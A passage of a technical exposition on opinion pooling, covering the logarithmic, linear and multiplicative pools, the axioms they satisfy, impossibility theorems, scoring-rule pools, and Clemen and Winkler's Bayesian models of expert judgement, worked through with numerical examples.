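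The other rules include versions of the logarithmic pool whose weights depend on what the experts report. Shared evidence never changes the ratio between two experts' odds. In the running example, expert 1's odds on A against C stay fifteen times expert 2's, whatever evidence they share. A group could therefore use equal weights if this ratio is below ten and weights of 0.8 and 0.2 otherwise. This rule is bizarre, but it satisfies external Bayesianity and preserves unanimity. Excluding it requires further axioms, and Dietrich and List found those in the literature technical and not compelling in themselves. In 2014 they concluded that a fully compelling characterization of the logarithmic pool was still missing.

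Dietrich's *A theory of Bayesian groups* (2019) largely filled this gap. It proves that, with more than two outcomes, only logarithmic pools with fixed weights adding up to 1 meet three requirements. The first is external Bayesianity, in a form that also covers evidence excluding some outcomes completely. The other two are mild. If every expert assigns equal probability to all outcomes, the pool must do the same, and the pool must be continuous, so that small changes in the reports never make it jump.

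Evidence that excludes outcomes makes such a difference because it removes part of the experts' opinions. If they learn that C is impossible, only their odds on A against B remain. The group's odds on A against B must be the same whether it pools before or after this news, so they cannot depend on what the experts thought about C. This requirement alone eliminates the rule with the changing weights.

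The same is true of every other pair of outcomes. The odds on A against C are the odds on A against B multiplied by the odds on B against C, so combining the experts' odds on A against C must give the same result as combining their odds for each of the other two pairs and multiplying the results. If the rule is continuous, it must therefore raise each expert's odds to a fixed power and multiply the results. Evidence that multiplies everyone's odds by four must also multiply the group's odds by four, so the powers must add to 1.

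Statisticians usually assume that evidence is never conclusive, so every outcome keeps some probability. Dietrich notes that the theorem does not rule out rules with changing weights in that setting. If the rule also has to work when every outcome gets probability zero from at least one expert, only dictatorships satisfy the axioms.

The requirement that the weights add up to 1 matters only for inconclusive evidence. Suppose both experts had a weight of 1, so that the group multiplied their probabilities and rescaled. If the experts learned that C is impossible, updating before or after pooling would give the same result, because the news multiplies probabilities by 1 or 0, and squaring these numbers doesn't change them. Elkin and Pettigrew define external Bayesianity only for news of this kind, so they count all such rules as satisfying it.

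By contrast, the positive test from the first section has likelihoods of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 for A, B and C, and with weights of 1 the order of pooling and updating changes the result. Pooling first gives (0.24, 0.36, 0.40). Updating first gives about (0.09, 0.28, 0.63), because each expert's report then includes the test result and pooling counts it twice.

### Shared and private information

Counting the result twice is correct if each expert ran a separate test and both came out positive, but it is a mistake if both experts saw the same test. The experts' reports are identical in the two cases, so no pooling function that depends only on the reports can be right in both.

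This is why Dietrich and List's question about shared and private information matters. They compare experts who have exactly the same information with experts who share only some fixed background knowledge. Koliander and colleagues single out the same two extremes for sensors and statistical models, which may all process the same data or each process different data.

Suppose every member of a climate panel gives a probability of 0.9 that greenhouse gas concentrations exceed a critical threshold. If they have all read the same studies, they agree on what the studies show, and the group has no reason to adopt any other number. But Dietrich and List argue that if each member started from a much lower probability and reached 0.9 because of private evidence, the group's probability should be above 0.9. The weather forecasters in the previous section were in this position when they both said 0.8.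 Likewise, experts who all arrive at 0.1 from separate evidence should have a group probability below 0.1.

The amount depends on where the experts started, as Dietrich (2010), in *Bayesian Group Belief*, explains with a similar example. Take two experts who have independent evidence and both say 0.9:

| Shared starting probability | Group probability |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.988 |
| 0.80 | 0.953 |
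| 0.90 | 0.900 |
| 0.95 | 0.810 |

In the first row, each expert's evidence raises the odds from even to 9 to 1. Together, the two pieces of evidence raise them to 81 to 1, a probability of 0.988. In the last row, both experts have found evidence against the event, so the group should give it a lower probability than either expert does. Unanimity preservation is therefore a good axiom only for experts who share the same information.

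External Bayesianity loses its justification in the same way, because that justification assumed that all the experts learned the same piece of evidence. If the experts have only private evidence and all update by the same likelihoods, they have made separate findings that happen to be equally strong. The group should then multiply by the likelihoods once for each expert, but the logarithmic pool would multiply by them only once.

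This problem doesn't arise for private evidence that excludes outcomes. Suppose A, B and C are equally likely at first, then expert 1 finds that C is impossible and expert 2 finds that B is. Together they know that A is true. The logarithmic pool gives A a probability of 1, because a zero from either expert rules an outcome out, while the linear pool gives it only 0.5. In *Support for geometric pooling*, Baccelli and Stewart (2023) characterize the logarithmic pool for groups whose members share a common prior, the probabilities they hold before seeing any evidence. They relate its advantage over the linear pool to the principle of using all the available evidence.

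In theory, any evidence can be represented as excluding some outcomes if the list of outcomes is detailed enough. In the 2019 paper, Dietrich gives the example of a group that has probabilities for the weather but not for weather forecasts. A forecast of rain excludes none of the outcomes on the group's list. It would exclude some if the list also distinguished "rain, after a forecast of rain" from "rain, after a forecast of sunshine", but the experts would then need probabilities for every combination of weather and forecast. Real groups form opinions on only a few events, so much of what they learn will not appear on their list.

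### The multiplicative pool

For private information, Dietrich and List replace external Bayesianity with individualwise Bayesianity. This axiom requires evidence to have the same effect whether one expert learns it before pooling or the whole group learns it afterwards. If the axiom fails, someone who controls the evidence can again change the result, this time by choosing whether to tell one expert beforehand or the whole group later.

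The multiplicative pool is the product of the experts' probabilities and a fixed calibrating distribution, rescaled to sum to 1. In the simplest version, the calibrating distribution gives every outcome the same probability, so it has no effect. For the running example, the products are 0.12, 0.09 and 0.05, which rescale to (0.462, 0.346, 0.192). This favours A over C more strongly than the logarithmic pool does, because it counts the two opinions as separate evidence and doesn't take the square root of their product. In the temperature example, the multiplicative pool is a bell curve centred on 15 degrees with a standard deviation of about 1.4 instead of 2.

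Dietrich and List proved that multiplicative pools are the only pooling functions that satisfy individualwise Bayesianity, provided that no expert gives any outcome a probability of zero. Multiplicative pools satisfy it because the group multiplies the same factors (the calibrating distribution, P₁, P₂ and L) whether expert 1 updates before pooling or the group updates afterwards.

For the other direction, suppose a rule satisfies the axiom and gives P₀ when every expert reports the uniform distribution. If expert 1 reports P₁ instead, they could have arrived at it by starting from the uniform distribution and learning evidence whose likelihoods are proportional to P₁. By the axiom, the group's new opinion must be P₀ updated on that evidence, which is P₀ times P₁, rescaled. Changing expert 2's report from uniform to P₂ likewise multiplies the result by P₂ and rescales it. Repeating this for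 the remaining experts shows that the rule is a multiplicative pool with P₀ as its calibrating distribution.

Dietrich (2019) proves in general that no rule can treat both kinds of inconclusive evidence correctly. For rules that weight the experts, this is because shared evidence requires the weights to add up to 1, while private evidence requires each weight to be 1, and both conditions can't hold with two or more experts.

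### Where the experts started

A uniform calibrating distribution is appropriate only if the experts began by considering all outcomes equally likely. Suppose 1% of patients have a certain disease, and two doctors each run a separate test on the same patient that raises their probability of disease to 10%. Multiplying their reports with a uniform calibrating distribution gives about 1.2%, which is far too low, since both tests pointed towards the disease. Each test raised the odds by a factor of 11, from 1:99 to 1:9. Together, the tests raise the odds by a factor of 121, to a probability of 55%.

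The error comes from counting the low starting probability twice, once in each report. With n experts, the product contains it n times, so the analyst has to divide by it n − 1 times. The calibrating distribution provides this correction. Dietrich derived the same formula directly from Bayes' rule in the 2010 paper and pointed out that the experts don't have to describe their evidence. The analyst only needs to know each expert's probabilities before and after seeing it, which is useful when the evidence is too complicated or personal to explain.

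If the experts started from different probabilities, Dietrich and List suggest pooling those first. The starting probabilities reflect background information that everyone shares, so the logarithmic pool is a reasonable way to combine them. The group then multiplies the result by the change that private evidence made to each expert's probabilities. They acknowledge that this requires a lot of information, and an analyst who has only the final reports cannot do it.

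The derivation also assumes that the experts' evidence is independent given the true outcome. This allows the doctors' test results to tend to agree because both depend on whether the patient is ill. The assumption fails if they also agree for some other reason, such as a contaminated blood sample that both laboratories used. When the experts' information partly overlaps, the group needs a more complicated formula or a statistical model of the dependence.

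Multiplicative pooling also relies on each expert having judged the strength of their own evidence correctly. Suppose two experts start from 0.5 and both say 0.9, but events they each rate at 0.9 happen only 75% of the time, which is odds of 3 to 1. If their evidence is independent, the group's odds should be 3 times 3, or 9 to 1, a probability of 0.9. The multiplicative pool gives 0.988. Multiplying compounds the experts' overconfidence, which averaging often reduces.

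When the assumptions do hold, the rule can recover everything the group knows. In Pettigrew and Weisberg's *Pooling, Products, and Priors*, two friends want to know how biased a coin is, and at first consider every possible bias equally likely. Each privately flips it 20 times, and one gets 5 heads while the other gets 15. Their combined data are 20 heads in 40 flips, and multiplying their distributions gives exactly the opinion that this evidence supports. The method works just as well if one of them has made fewer flips. A linear pool has two peaks, one for each friend. The equal-weight logarithmic pool has its peak in the right place but is too wide, because it corresponds to 10 heads in 20 flips, which is half their evidence.

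Pettigrew and Weisberg also consider someone who doesn't know the other person's starting probabilities and so can't divide by them. Multiplying the two final opinions then has the same effect as combining both people's starting probabilities and updating the result on all the evidence. That can be sensible if the other person's starting probabilities reflect insight, such as experience with similar coins.

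### The order in which one consults peers

Philosophers call the multiplicative pool with a uniform calibrating distribution "upco", short for "updating on the credences of others". In *Jeffrey Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025) defend it with an argument that doesn't mention private evidence directly. Suppose you are 40% confident that a candidate will win an election, and then read a column by someone equally competent and well informed who says 80%. Averaging would give 60%. Upco multiplies your odds of 2 to 3 by the columnist's 4 to 1, which gives 8 to 3, or about 73%.

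Your other opinions, such as which party will win a majority, now have to change too. The usual method is Jeffrey conditionalization, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. You keep your probabilities for everything else given that the candidate wins, and given that the candidate loses, and average them using the new 73% and 27% as weights. You then read a second column, about a candidate for another seat, and repeat the procedure. Pettigrew and Weisberg argue that it shouldn't matter which column you read first.

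In their numerical example, you start with these probabilities for the two candidates, E and F:

| | F wins | F loses |
|---|---|---|
| E wins | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| E loses | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The first columnist gives E 80% and the second gives F 60%. With upco, the probability that both win becomes 18/29, or 0.62, whichever columnist you read first. Before rescaling, reading the first columnist multiplies the top row of the table by 8 and the bottom row by 2, and reading the second multiplies the left column by 6 and the right column by 4. The result is the same in either order because these are all multiplications. With averaging, the probability that both win is 0.456 if you read about E first and 0.479 if you read about F first.

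They prove that upco is the only rule that always makes the order irrelevant and also meets four conditions. The rule must be continuous. If both people say 50%, the result must be 50%. If one says 50%, the result must rise when the other's probability rises. Swapping the two people's opinions must not change the result, which is reasonable only if they are equally competent and well informed. Without this last condition, ignoring all columnists would also qualify, since the order makes no difference to someone who ignores them.

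Pettigrew and Weisberg do not claim that upco is always the best rule, and they accept that order sometimes matters, for example when a pundit gives a worse answer because they are offended at being consulted second. A more common problem is that you and the columnist may both have formed your opinions from the same poll, in which case upco counts the poll twice. This happens whichever order you read the columns in, so the theorem does not rule it out. The argument shows that upco is consistent, but its accuracy still depends on the evidence behind the opinions and on what both people believed before they saw it.

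The case for upco is therefore strongest when people have separate evidence. As the previous section explained, nobody can defer to each of two experts individually and also average their opinions when they differ, unless the experts are certain to agree. *Pooling, Products, and Priors* shows that upco avoids this problem in a significant range of cases.

### Pooling after a discussion

Discussion can turn private information into shared information. In the earlier example, two experts start from 0.5 and independent evidence brings each of them to 0.9. If they have never spoken, the multiplicative pool correctly gives 0.988, while the logarithmic pool stays at 0.9 because it counts only half of the evidence.

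Now suppose the experts share their evidence before reporting, and each updates on what the other has found, so both report 0.988. The logarithmic pool correctly gives 0.988. The multiplicative pool would count both pieces of evidence twice and give 0.9998, which lowers the estimated chance of error from about 1 in 80 to about 1 in 6,600.

Neither rule is right if the experts discuss only some of their evidence, or if only some of the experts talk to each other. Dietrich and List note that such cases need a more complicated pooling function that accounts for which experts share which information.

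## Conflicts between the axioms, and what accuracy a fixed rule can promise

The linear pool has the marginalization property but isn't externally Bayesian. In the running example, its probability for A depends on whether the experts learn that C is impossible before or after pooling. The logarithmic pool is externally Bayesian but lacks the marginalization property, so its probability for A falls from 0.398 to 0.380 if someone merges B and C before pooling. A rule that satisfied both axioms would avoid both problems.

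### Marginalization against external Bayesianity

*A Conflict Between Two Axioms for Combining Subjective Distributions* (Genest, 1984) showed that two appealing axioms together lead to a consensus that ignores all but one of the opinions. As Pennock and Wellman (2013) state the result in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, only a dictatorship can have the marginalization property, be externally Bayesian and preserve unanimity. A dictatorship has all three properties because one person's coherent opinions don't depend on how anyone groups the outcomes or on when the group pools.

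The conflict follows from results in the previous two sections. With more than two outcomes, only linear pools satisfy both marginalization and unanimity preservation. Raiffa showed that updating a linear pool shifts weight towards the experts who gave the news a higher probability. Expert 1 therefore gains weight when C is ruled out, unless one expert already had all the weight. If the experts update before pooling, the weights stay the same. Because the two experts' updated probabilities for A differ, the two orders give different pooled probabilities for A. The same argument works with more than two experts if one expert with positive weight, but not all of it, reports expert 1's distribution and everyone else reports expert 2's.

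With only two outcomes there is no conflict, because there is no detail to ignore. The logarithmic pool then satisfies both axioms.

A group can sometimes avoid the problem by fixing part of the procedure. If it settles the list of outcomes before anyone knows the experts' opinions, nobody can exploit the logarithmic pool's sensitivity to that list. If all the evidence is in before the experts report, the linear pool's sensitivity to timing doesn't matter. A standing panel that keeps receiving new questions and new evidence can't do either of these things.

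A similar problem arises when an analyst pools a forecast in steps. In an example with figures from Pennock and Wellman, two economists consider whether interest rates and inflation will rise:

| | Economist 1 | Economist 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rates rise | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Inflation rises, if interest rates rise | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Inflation rises, if they don't | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.45 |

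Multiplying the first two averages gives a probability of 0.30 that both will rise. If the analyst had asked about inflation first, and then about interest rates given inflation, the same opinions would have given 0.333. Averaging the economists' probabilities that both will rise, 0.08 and 0.64, gives 0.36.

Pennock and Wellman prove that this problem extends beyond averaging. To be consistent, a rule that pools events one at a time would need to satisfy both marginalization, for the first event, and external Bayesianity, for the last. Norman Dalkey, who developed Delphi, had already published a version of this impossibility result in 1975.

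### When the experts agree that two events are unrelated

Suppose two experts think that a frost tonight and a rail strike tomorrow are independent, meaning that neither event makes the other more or less likely. One expert gives each event a probability of 0.8 and the other gives each 0.2. Their probabilities for the four combinations, and the equal-weight pools, are:

| | Frost and strike | Frost only | Strike only | Neither |
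|---|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| The other | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Linear pool | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Both pools give each event a probability of 0.5, so if the events are independent, the probability of both should be 0.25, but the linear pool gives 0.34. According to Pennock and Wellman, the statistician Yule recognised in 1903 that averaging can hide an independence that both distributions share.

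The correlation makes sense if exactly one of the experts has the right probabilities and nobody knows which. A frost is then evidence for the expert who expected it. That expert's chance of being right rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the probability of a strike rises to 0.68 (0.34 divided by 0.5). But this assumes that the expert who has the right probability for frost also has the right one for a rail strike.

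Independence preservation is the axiom that two events must be independent in the pool if every expert considers them independent. The logarithmic pool satisfies it here. Two events are independent exactly when the probability of both, multiplied by the probability of neither, equals the product of the two remaining probabilities. For the expert who expects both events, 0.64 × 0.04 equals 0.16 × 0.16. Logarithmic pooling raises each expert's probabilities to a power and multiplies the results across experts, so if this equation holds for every expert, it also holds for the pool.

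All the pools in the previous two sections give each outcome a score based only on the experts' probabilities for that outcome, then rescale the scores to add up to 1. However, Genest and the mathematician Carl Wagner proved in 1987 that with five or more outcomes, the only rules of this kind that preserve independence for every pair of events are dictatorships.

The number five matters because, with five outcomes, at least one of the four probabilities in the equation has to be a sum. Suppose a school might close if there is both a frost and a strike, and will otherwise stay open. "Frost and strike" then covers two outcomes, one with the school closed and one with it open. Two experts agree that frost and strike are independent and that each has a probability of 0.5, so each of the four combinations has a probability of 0.25. They disagree only about the probability that the school closes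 if both events happen, which one expert puts at 0.9 and the other at 0.1.

The equal-weight geometric averages are 0.075 for each of the two outcomes with both events, and 0.25 for each of the other three. After rescaling, the probability of both frost and strike is 0.167. The overall probability of each event is 0.444, so if they were independent, their joint probability would be 0.198. The experts' disagreement about a school has made frost and strike negatively correlated in the pooled forecast. It has also lowered the probability of frost, on which the experts agreed.

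Dietrich and List doubt that a pool should preserve every independence, because some are accidents. On a roll of a fair die, "an even number" and "at most 2" are independent only because the numbers happen to work out, and a slightly loaded die would make them dependent. Dietrich and List find it more plausible to preserve only the independence that comes from the causal structure. Pennock and Wellman tried a weaker requirement, which covers only the basic events on the list and not combinations of them. They found that rules of the kind in Genest and Wagner's theorem still can't meet it if they preserve unanimity and aren't dictatorships. If unanimity doesn't have to be preserved, one rule that qualifies ignores the experts and gives every outcome the same probability.

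Pennock and Wellman also proved that the logarithmic pool preserves any agreement among the experts that two events are independent given all the other events on the list. If the experts agree that frost causes both burst pipes and icy roads, and that these are otherwise unrelated, the pool keeps the two effects independent given a frost. It does not always preserve the independence of two causes that share an effect, such as the frost and the strike that might each close the school.

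This is a real weakness, because frosts and strikes are independent through being causally separate, not by coincidence. An analyst could preserve their independence by pooling the probabilities of a frost, a strike and a closure separately. But this requires pooling in steps, as with the two economists, so it gives a definite answer only if everyone agrees on the order of the steps.

### Whose probabilities are they?

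The Bayesian statisticians Dennis Lindley and Simon French objected to choosing a pool by axioms. For a Bayesian, the rules of probability govern one person's beliefs. A pooled distribution is nobody's belief, so there is no obvious reason for it to respond to evidence as a person's beliefs should. A decision maker who wants to learn from the experts should treat their reports as evidence and apply Bayes' rule. The result may well violate the axioms, as it would if Mr X used a professor's answer about extraterrestrials to judge that professor's answer about Nixon's residence.

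French also distinguished groups that have a decision to make from groups that only have to state a probability, a distinction *The Group Consensus Problem* explains with the example of forecasting the weather. French called the second group's task the "text-book problem". The objection is hardest to answer in this case, because there is no decision maker whose beliefs could settle which probability is right.

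A defender of the axioms can reply that a number may have consequences even if nobody believes it, so it matters who can influence it. Dietrich and List defend marginalization and external Bayesianity partly as protection against people who choose the questions or control the release of evidence. A fixed rule is also transparent, since the parties can agree on it before they know the reports and check the calculation afterwards. The Bayesian alternative needs a detailed model of the experts. If there is no real decision maker, someone has to invent that model, and the parties may not trust that person.

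This is a good argument for fixing some rule in advance, but a weaker one for any particular axiom, because Genest's theorem shows that no acceptable rule prevents both kinds of manipulation. It is also an argument about procedure, and a rule that is transparent and hard to manipulate can still give bad forecasts.

### What averaging guarantees

The linear pool's Brier score is never worse than the weighted average of the experts' scores, regardless of what the experts know, how independent they are or whether they are honest.

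Suppose the experts give an event probabilities p₁ and p₂, the linear pool is p, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Then

w₁(p₁ − x)² + w₂(p₂ − x)² = (p − x)² + w₁(p₁ − p)² + w₂(p₂ − p)².

The left-hand side is the experts' average score, and the first term on the right is the pool's score. The remaining terms measure how far the experts are from the pool and can't be negative. We can derive the equation by writing p₁ − x as (p₁ − p) + (p − x), doing the same for p₂, and expanding the squares. The cross terms cancel because p is the weighted average of p₁ and p₂, so the experts' weighted deviations from it add to zero.

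In the running example, the experts give A probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, and the equal-weight pool is 0.4. If A does not occur, the experts' Brier scores are 0.36 and 0.04, an average of 0.20, while the pool scores 0.16. If A occurs, the experts average 0.40 and the pool scores 0.36. The pool is better by 0.04 in both cases. This also explains why the two weather forecasters' pool scored better than either of them. The whole improvement came from the 32 days on which they disagreed.

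The pool is guaranteed to do at least as well as picking an expert at random according to the weights, but not as well as the best expert. When A does not occur, for example, expert 2's score of 0.04 is much better than the pool's 0.16. If the experts all agree, pooling gives no improvement, even when separate evidence would justify a much more confident forecast. The guarantee also compares the pool only with the forecasts the experts actually gave, so it leaves open whether they would have given better ones after a discussion.

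### A pool for every score

The Brier score is one of many proper scoring rules, which give forecasters their best expected score when they report the probabilities they actually believe. Another is the log score, the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for both. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, showed how to construct a pool, which they call the quasi-arithmetic pool, for each proper scoring rule.

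For a yes-or-no event, a forecaster's stake is the difference between their score if the event doesn't happen and their score if it does. With the Brier score, a forecast of p has a stake of p² − (1 − p)² = 2p − 1. With the log score, the stake is the log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The quasi-arithmetic pool is the forecast whose stake equals the weighted average of the experts' stakes. This means averaging the probabilities under the Brier score, which gives the linear pool, and averaging the log odds under the log score, which gives the logarithmic pool.

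Neyman and Roughgarden prove that each pool beats the experts' average, on the scoring rule matched to it, by the same amount whichever outcome occurs. In the running example, the logarithmic pool for A against "not A" gives A a probability of 0.380. Its log score is 0.092 better than the experts' average whether A occurs (0.968 against 1.060) or not (0.478 against 0.570).

No other forecast can guarantee as much. One that did would have to score at least as well as the pool whether or not A occurred. Someone who believed the pool's probability would then expect to score at least as well by reporting this other forecast, but under a proper scoring rule, an honest report has a strictly better expected score than any other. On the log score, the linear pool of 0.4 also beats the experts' average score in both cases, but by only 0.059 if A doesn't occur.

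A pool can do badly when judged by the score that corresponds to a different pool. If two experts give an event probabilities of 0.5 and 0.001, their equal-weight logarithmic pool is about 0.03. If the event happens, the pool's Brier score is 0.94, much worse than the experts' average of 0.62. Neyman and Roughgarden regard the choice of score as a value judgement, since forecasts of 0.01 and 0.001 are very different under the log score but nearly the same under the Brier score. On this view, the analyst should choose a pool by deciding how much such differences matter, rather than by applying the axioms about evidence and questions.

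The quasi-arithmetic pools have their own axioms, however. One is that replacing a subgroup's forecasts with their pool, weighted by the subgroup's total weight, doesn't change the overall result. Another is that if the experts all give the same forecast, the pool keeps it. Neyman and Roughgarden acknowledge that the second axiom may be undesirable when the experts have different evidence.

The theorem also implies that experts who are paid according to their scores can guarantee a gain by colluding, even though each expert acting alone does best by being honest. If the two experts secretly agree to each report their pool of 0.4, instead of 0.6 and 0.2, their total Brier score improves by 0.08 whether or not A occurs.

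### Learning the weights

All these guarantees take the weights as given. If the experts make many forecasts, the analyst can learn weights from the results. The usual measure of success is regret, the difference between the analyst's total score and the total that the best fixed weights, known only in hindsight, would have achieved. This is a demanding comparison because the best weights may do considerably better than the best single expert.

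For scores with an upper limit, such as the Brier score, Neyman and Roughgarden show that the analyst can learn good weights by shifting them slightly after each result in the direction that would have improved the latest score. Total regret then grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of forecasts, so the average regret per forecast shrinks towards zero, even if an adversary chooses all the forecasts and results. The method works because, when the pool matches the score, mixing two sets of weights never gives a worse score than the average of their separate scores. Small improvements therefore can't leave the analyst stuck at weights that are better than similar ones but not the best overall.

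The guarantee becomes useful only after many forecasts. For two experts and yes-or-no events, the bound on average Brier regret is 3 divided by the square root of the number of forecasts. After 100 forecasts the bound is 0.3, which is larger than the Brier score of 0.25 that anyone can get by always forecasting 0.5. After 10,000 it is 0.03. Actual regret may be much lower, but an analyst with a few dozen past forecasts can't rely on the theorem to guarantee good weights.

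The log score has no upper limit, so a single terrible forecast can ruin a logarithmic pool. Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, give an example with two experts and an adversary. Suppose there will be 100 forecasts and the analyst starts with equal weights. The adversary makes one expert give an event a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰, practically zero, makes the other give it 0.5, and then makes it happen. The logarithmic pool scores about 50, while the second expert scores 0.7. If the second expert is perfect from then on, the analyst can never make up the difference. With more forecasts, the adversary can use an even smaller probability, so the average regret doesn't shrink. A linear pool would have given the event a probability of about 0.25 and scored only 1.4. Researchers had already found methods of learning linear weights that have very low regret on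 the log score.

Neyman and Roughgarden obtain a similar result for logarithmic pools by assuming that every expert is calibrated. The adversary can still choose how the experts' forecasts relate to one another, but an event to which an expert gives a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰ must be that rare. Under this assumption, their algorithm's expected regret grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number of forecasts. The guarantee still holds if the experts are somewhat overconfident, as long as none understates an outcome's probability by more than some fixed factor. An expert who gives a probability of one in a million to things that happen once in a hundred times is wrong by a factor of 10,000, and the guarantee would be of little use to a group with such a member.

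## Clemen and Winkler's Bayesian models of expert judgement

A pooling function takes only the experts' reports as inputs. If one expert always exaggerates, or two trained in the same laboratory, the function can allow for this only if someone has built it into the weights. The supra-Bayesian approach lets a decision maker use such knowledge directly, by treating each report as evidence and applying Bayes' rule. Clemen and Winkler spent more than twenty years developing models to make the approach usable.

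Winkler began this work in 1968 with *The Consensus of Subjective Probability Distributions*, which proposed, among other methods, treating an expert's distribution as if it summarised a sample of observations. The decision analyst Peter Morris generalised the idea in 1974. According to *Learning from Experts* (2008), a survey of this literature, Morris compared consulting an expert to performing an experiment. An expert who gives a probability of 0.9 is expressing what they know, but the decision maker treats it as an observation and interprets it according to when the expert tends to say 0.9.

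Suppose an expert says 0.9 before 60% of the events that happen and before 20% of those that don't. Hearing 0.9 then triples the decision maker's odds, so a decision maker who started at 0.5 should move to 0.75, not 0.9. If the percentages were the other way round, the expert would be just as informative, but the decision maker should move to 0.25. A weighted average can't produce 0.25 here, because it always moves towards the expert's number.

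### What the likelihood must capture

The difficult part is the likelihood, which is the probability of the experts' reports given each possible outcome. Mitchell (2013), in *The Recalibrated and Copula Opinion Pools*, says it has to capture the experts' bias, precision and dependence. Bias is a tendency to err in one direction, and precision is how close an expert usually comes once the bias is removed. Dependence concerns the whole group, so the decision maker cannot model the experts one at a time.

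Even a small problem requires many numbers. If three experts each report a probability in tenths, from 0 to 1, there are 1,331 possible combinations of reports. The decision maker needs a probability for each combination given that the event happens, and another given that it doesn't. Because each set of probabilities must add up to 1, that leaves 2,660 numbers to specify. Nobody can supply these by introspection, and few experts have a record long enough to estimate them from. Morris wrote in 1977 that building general models of dependence was one of the field's future challenges, and Mitchell found that it still was thirty-five years later.

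In practice, the decision maker has to assume a simple form for the likelihood and set a few parameters, and the choice of form can matter as much as the parameter values.

### Four models for a single event

Clemen and Winkler (1990), in *Unanimity and Compromise Among Probability Forecasters*, asked whether a decision maker should adopt a probability that two forecasters agree on. They compared several Bayesian models, including the four below. As an example, a decision maker might start at a probability of 0.5 and hear 0.6 from each of three experts.

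The independence model assumes that the experts' reports are independent given the outcome. The decision maker multiplies the prior odds by a likelihood ratio for each expert. If the experts are calibrated and started from 0.5, a report of 0.6 has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, because it moves even odds to 3 to 2. Three such reports move even prior odds to 1.5³, or 3.375, which is a probability of 0.771. This is the multiplicative pool, but the decision maker can replace 1.5 with another ratio for an expert who is not calibrated.

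The statisticians Christian Genest and Mark Schervish showed in 1985 what a decision maker can do without a full likelihood. For each expert, the decision maker states the average report to expect, μ, and a coefficient λ for how strongly the event's probability varies with the report. A report of p then counts as

p₀ + λ(p − μ),

where p₀ is the decision maker's prior. The adjusted reports go into the independence model. With μ at 0.5 and λ at 1, the answer is again 0.771. If λ is 0.5, each 0.6 counts as only 0.55, and the answer falls to 0.646. If the decision maker expected these experts to say 0.6 on average, their reports contain no news and the probability stays at 0.5. If the expected report was 0.7 and λ is 1, three reports of 0.6 are evidence against the event and lower its probability to 0.23.

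The Bernoulli model goes back to Winkler's 1968 proposal. It treats each expert as having seen a number of similar cases, and takes the expert's probability to be the proportion in which the event happened. If each of the three experts has seen ten separate cases, six of them successes, together they have seen eighteen successes in thirty, which gives 0.6. In general the model gives a weighted average, with weights proportional to the number of cases each expert's knowledge is worth, so it provides a Bayesian justification for the linear pool. The decision maker's prior can enter as one more expert. If it is worth two cases, one of them a success, it lowers the answer only to 0.594.

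The normal model assumes that the experts' log odds follow a multivariate normal distribution, with means that depend on whether the event happens and variances and correlations that don't. Suppose three experts are equally good, each is calibrated when taken alone, and their log odds have a correlation of r given the outcome. If all three report 0.6, the decision maker's log odds are 3/(1 + 2r) times those of a single report. The combined probability is 0.771 when r is 0, and 0.6 when r is 1, because the second and third experts then only repeat the first. When r is 0.25, the three experts count as two independent ones, so the odds are 1.5², or 2.25, and the probability is 0.692. This is the same as averaging the log odds and then extremizing by an amount set by the correlation.

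| Model | Assumption in this example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Calibrated experts with separate evidence | 0.771 |
| Normal | Calibrated experts with a correlation of 0.25 | 0.692 |
| Genest–Schervish | Reports that deserve half their face value | 0.646 |
| Bernoulli | Experts who have seen separate samples of similar cases | 0.600 |

The independence model gives 0.771 and the Bernoulli model gives 0.6, although both treat the experts as having separate information, because that information is about different things. In the independence model, the experts are like three geologists who each run a different test for oil under the same field. Each favourable test is further evidence that the field contains oil, so three tests at 0.6 justify more confidence than one. In the Bernoulli model, the experts are like three doctors who have each given a drug to ten patients and seen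 six recover. Their combined records make it more certain that the recovery rate is about 60%, but the next patient's chance of recovery stays at 60%.

The geologists' reports are independent given the outcome. The doctors' reports are independent given the recovery rate, but not given the next patient's outcome, because the reports and that outcome all depend on the same unknown rate.

Shared information complicates the Bernoulli model too, as Clemen showed in *Combining Overlapping Information* (1987). Suppose two doctors each have records of twenty patients, twelve of whom recovered, so each puts the probability of recovery at 0.6. Ten of the patients appear in both sets of records. If nine of those ten recovered, each doctor saw only three recoveries among their other ten patients, so fifteen of the thirty patients recovered and the right probability is 0.5. If only three of the shared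 patients recovered, twenty-one of the thirty did, and the right probability is 0.7.

Clemen and Winkler called unanimity preservation the unanimity principle. Their more general compromise principle requires the combined probability to lie between the lowest and highest forecasts when the forecasts differ. The Bernoulli model with separate samples satisfies both principles, but the independence model generally satisfies neither. Clemen and Winkler treated conformance to these principles as a partly empirical question. They fitted the models to a large set of weather forecasts and compared how well each one reproduced the pattern of conformance in the data.

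### The normal model for quantities

Winkler (1981), in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, assumed that experts' errors in forecasting a quantity, such as next year's inflation, follow a multivariate normal distribution. After correcting any known bias, the decision maker needs only the variance of each expert's errors and the correlation between each pair of experts' errors. Clemen and Winkler (1986), who applied the model to economic forecasts, argued that the total of errors from many sources should be roughly normal, and that the model is a natural way to represent shared information.

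If the decision maker has no other information, the combined distribution is normal. For two experts whose errors have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation r, its mean is a weighted average of their forecasts in which expert 1 has a weight of

(σ₂² − rσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

and expert 2 has the rest. Suppose expert 1 forecasts 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and expert 2 forecasts 13 with a standard deviation of 2:

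| Correlation | Weight on expert 1 | Weight on expert 2 | Combined forecast | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 10.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 10.0 | 1.0 |
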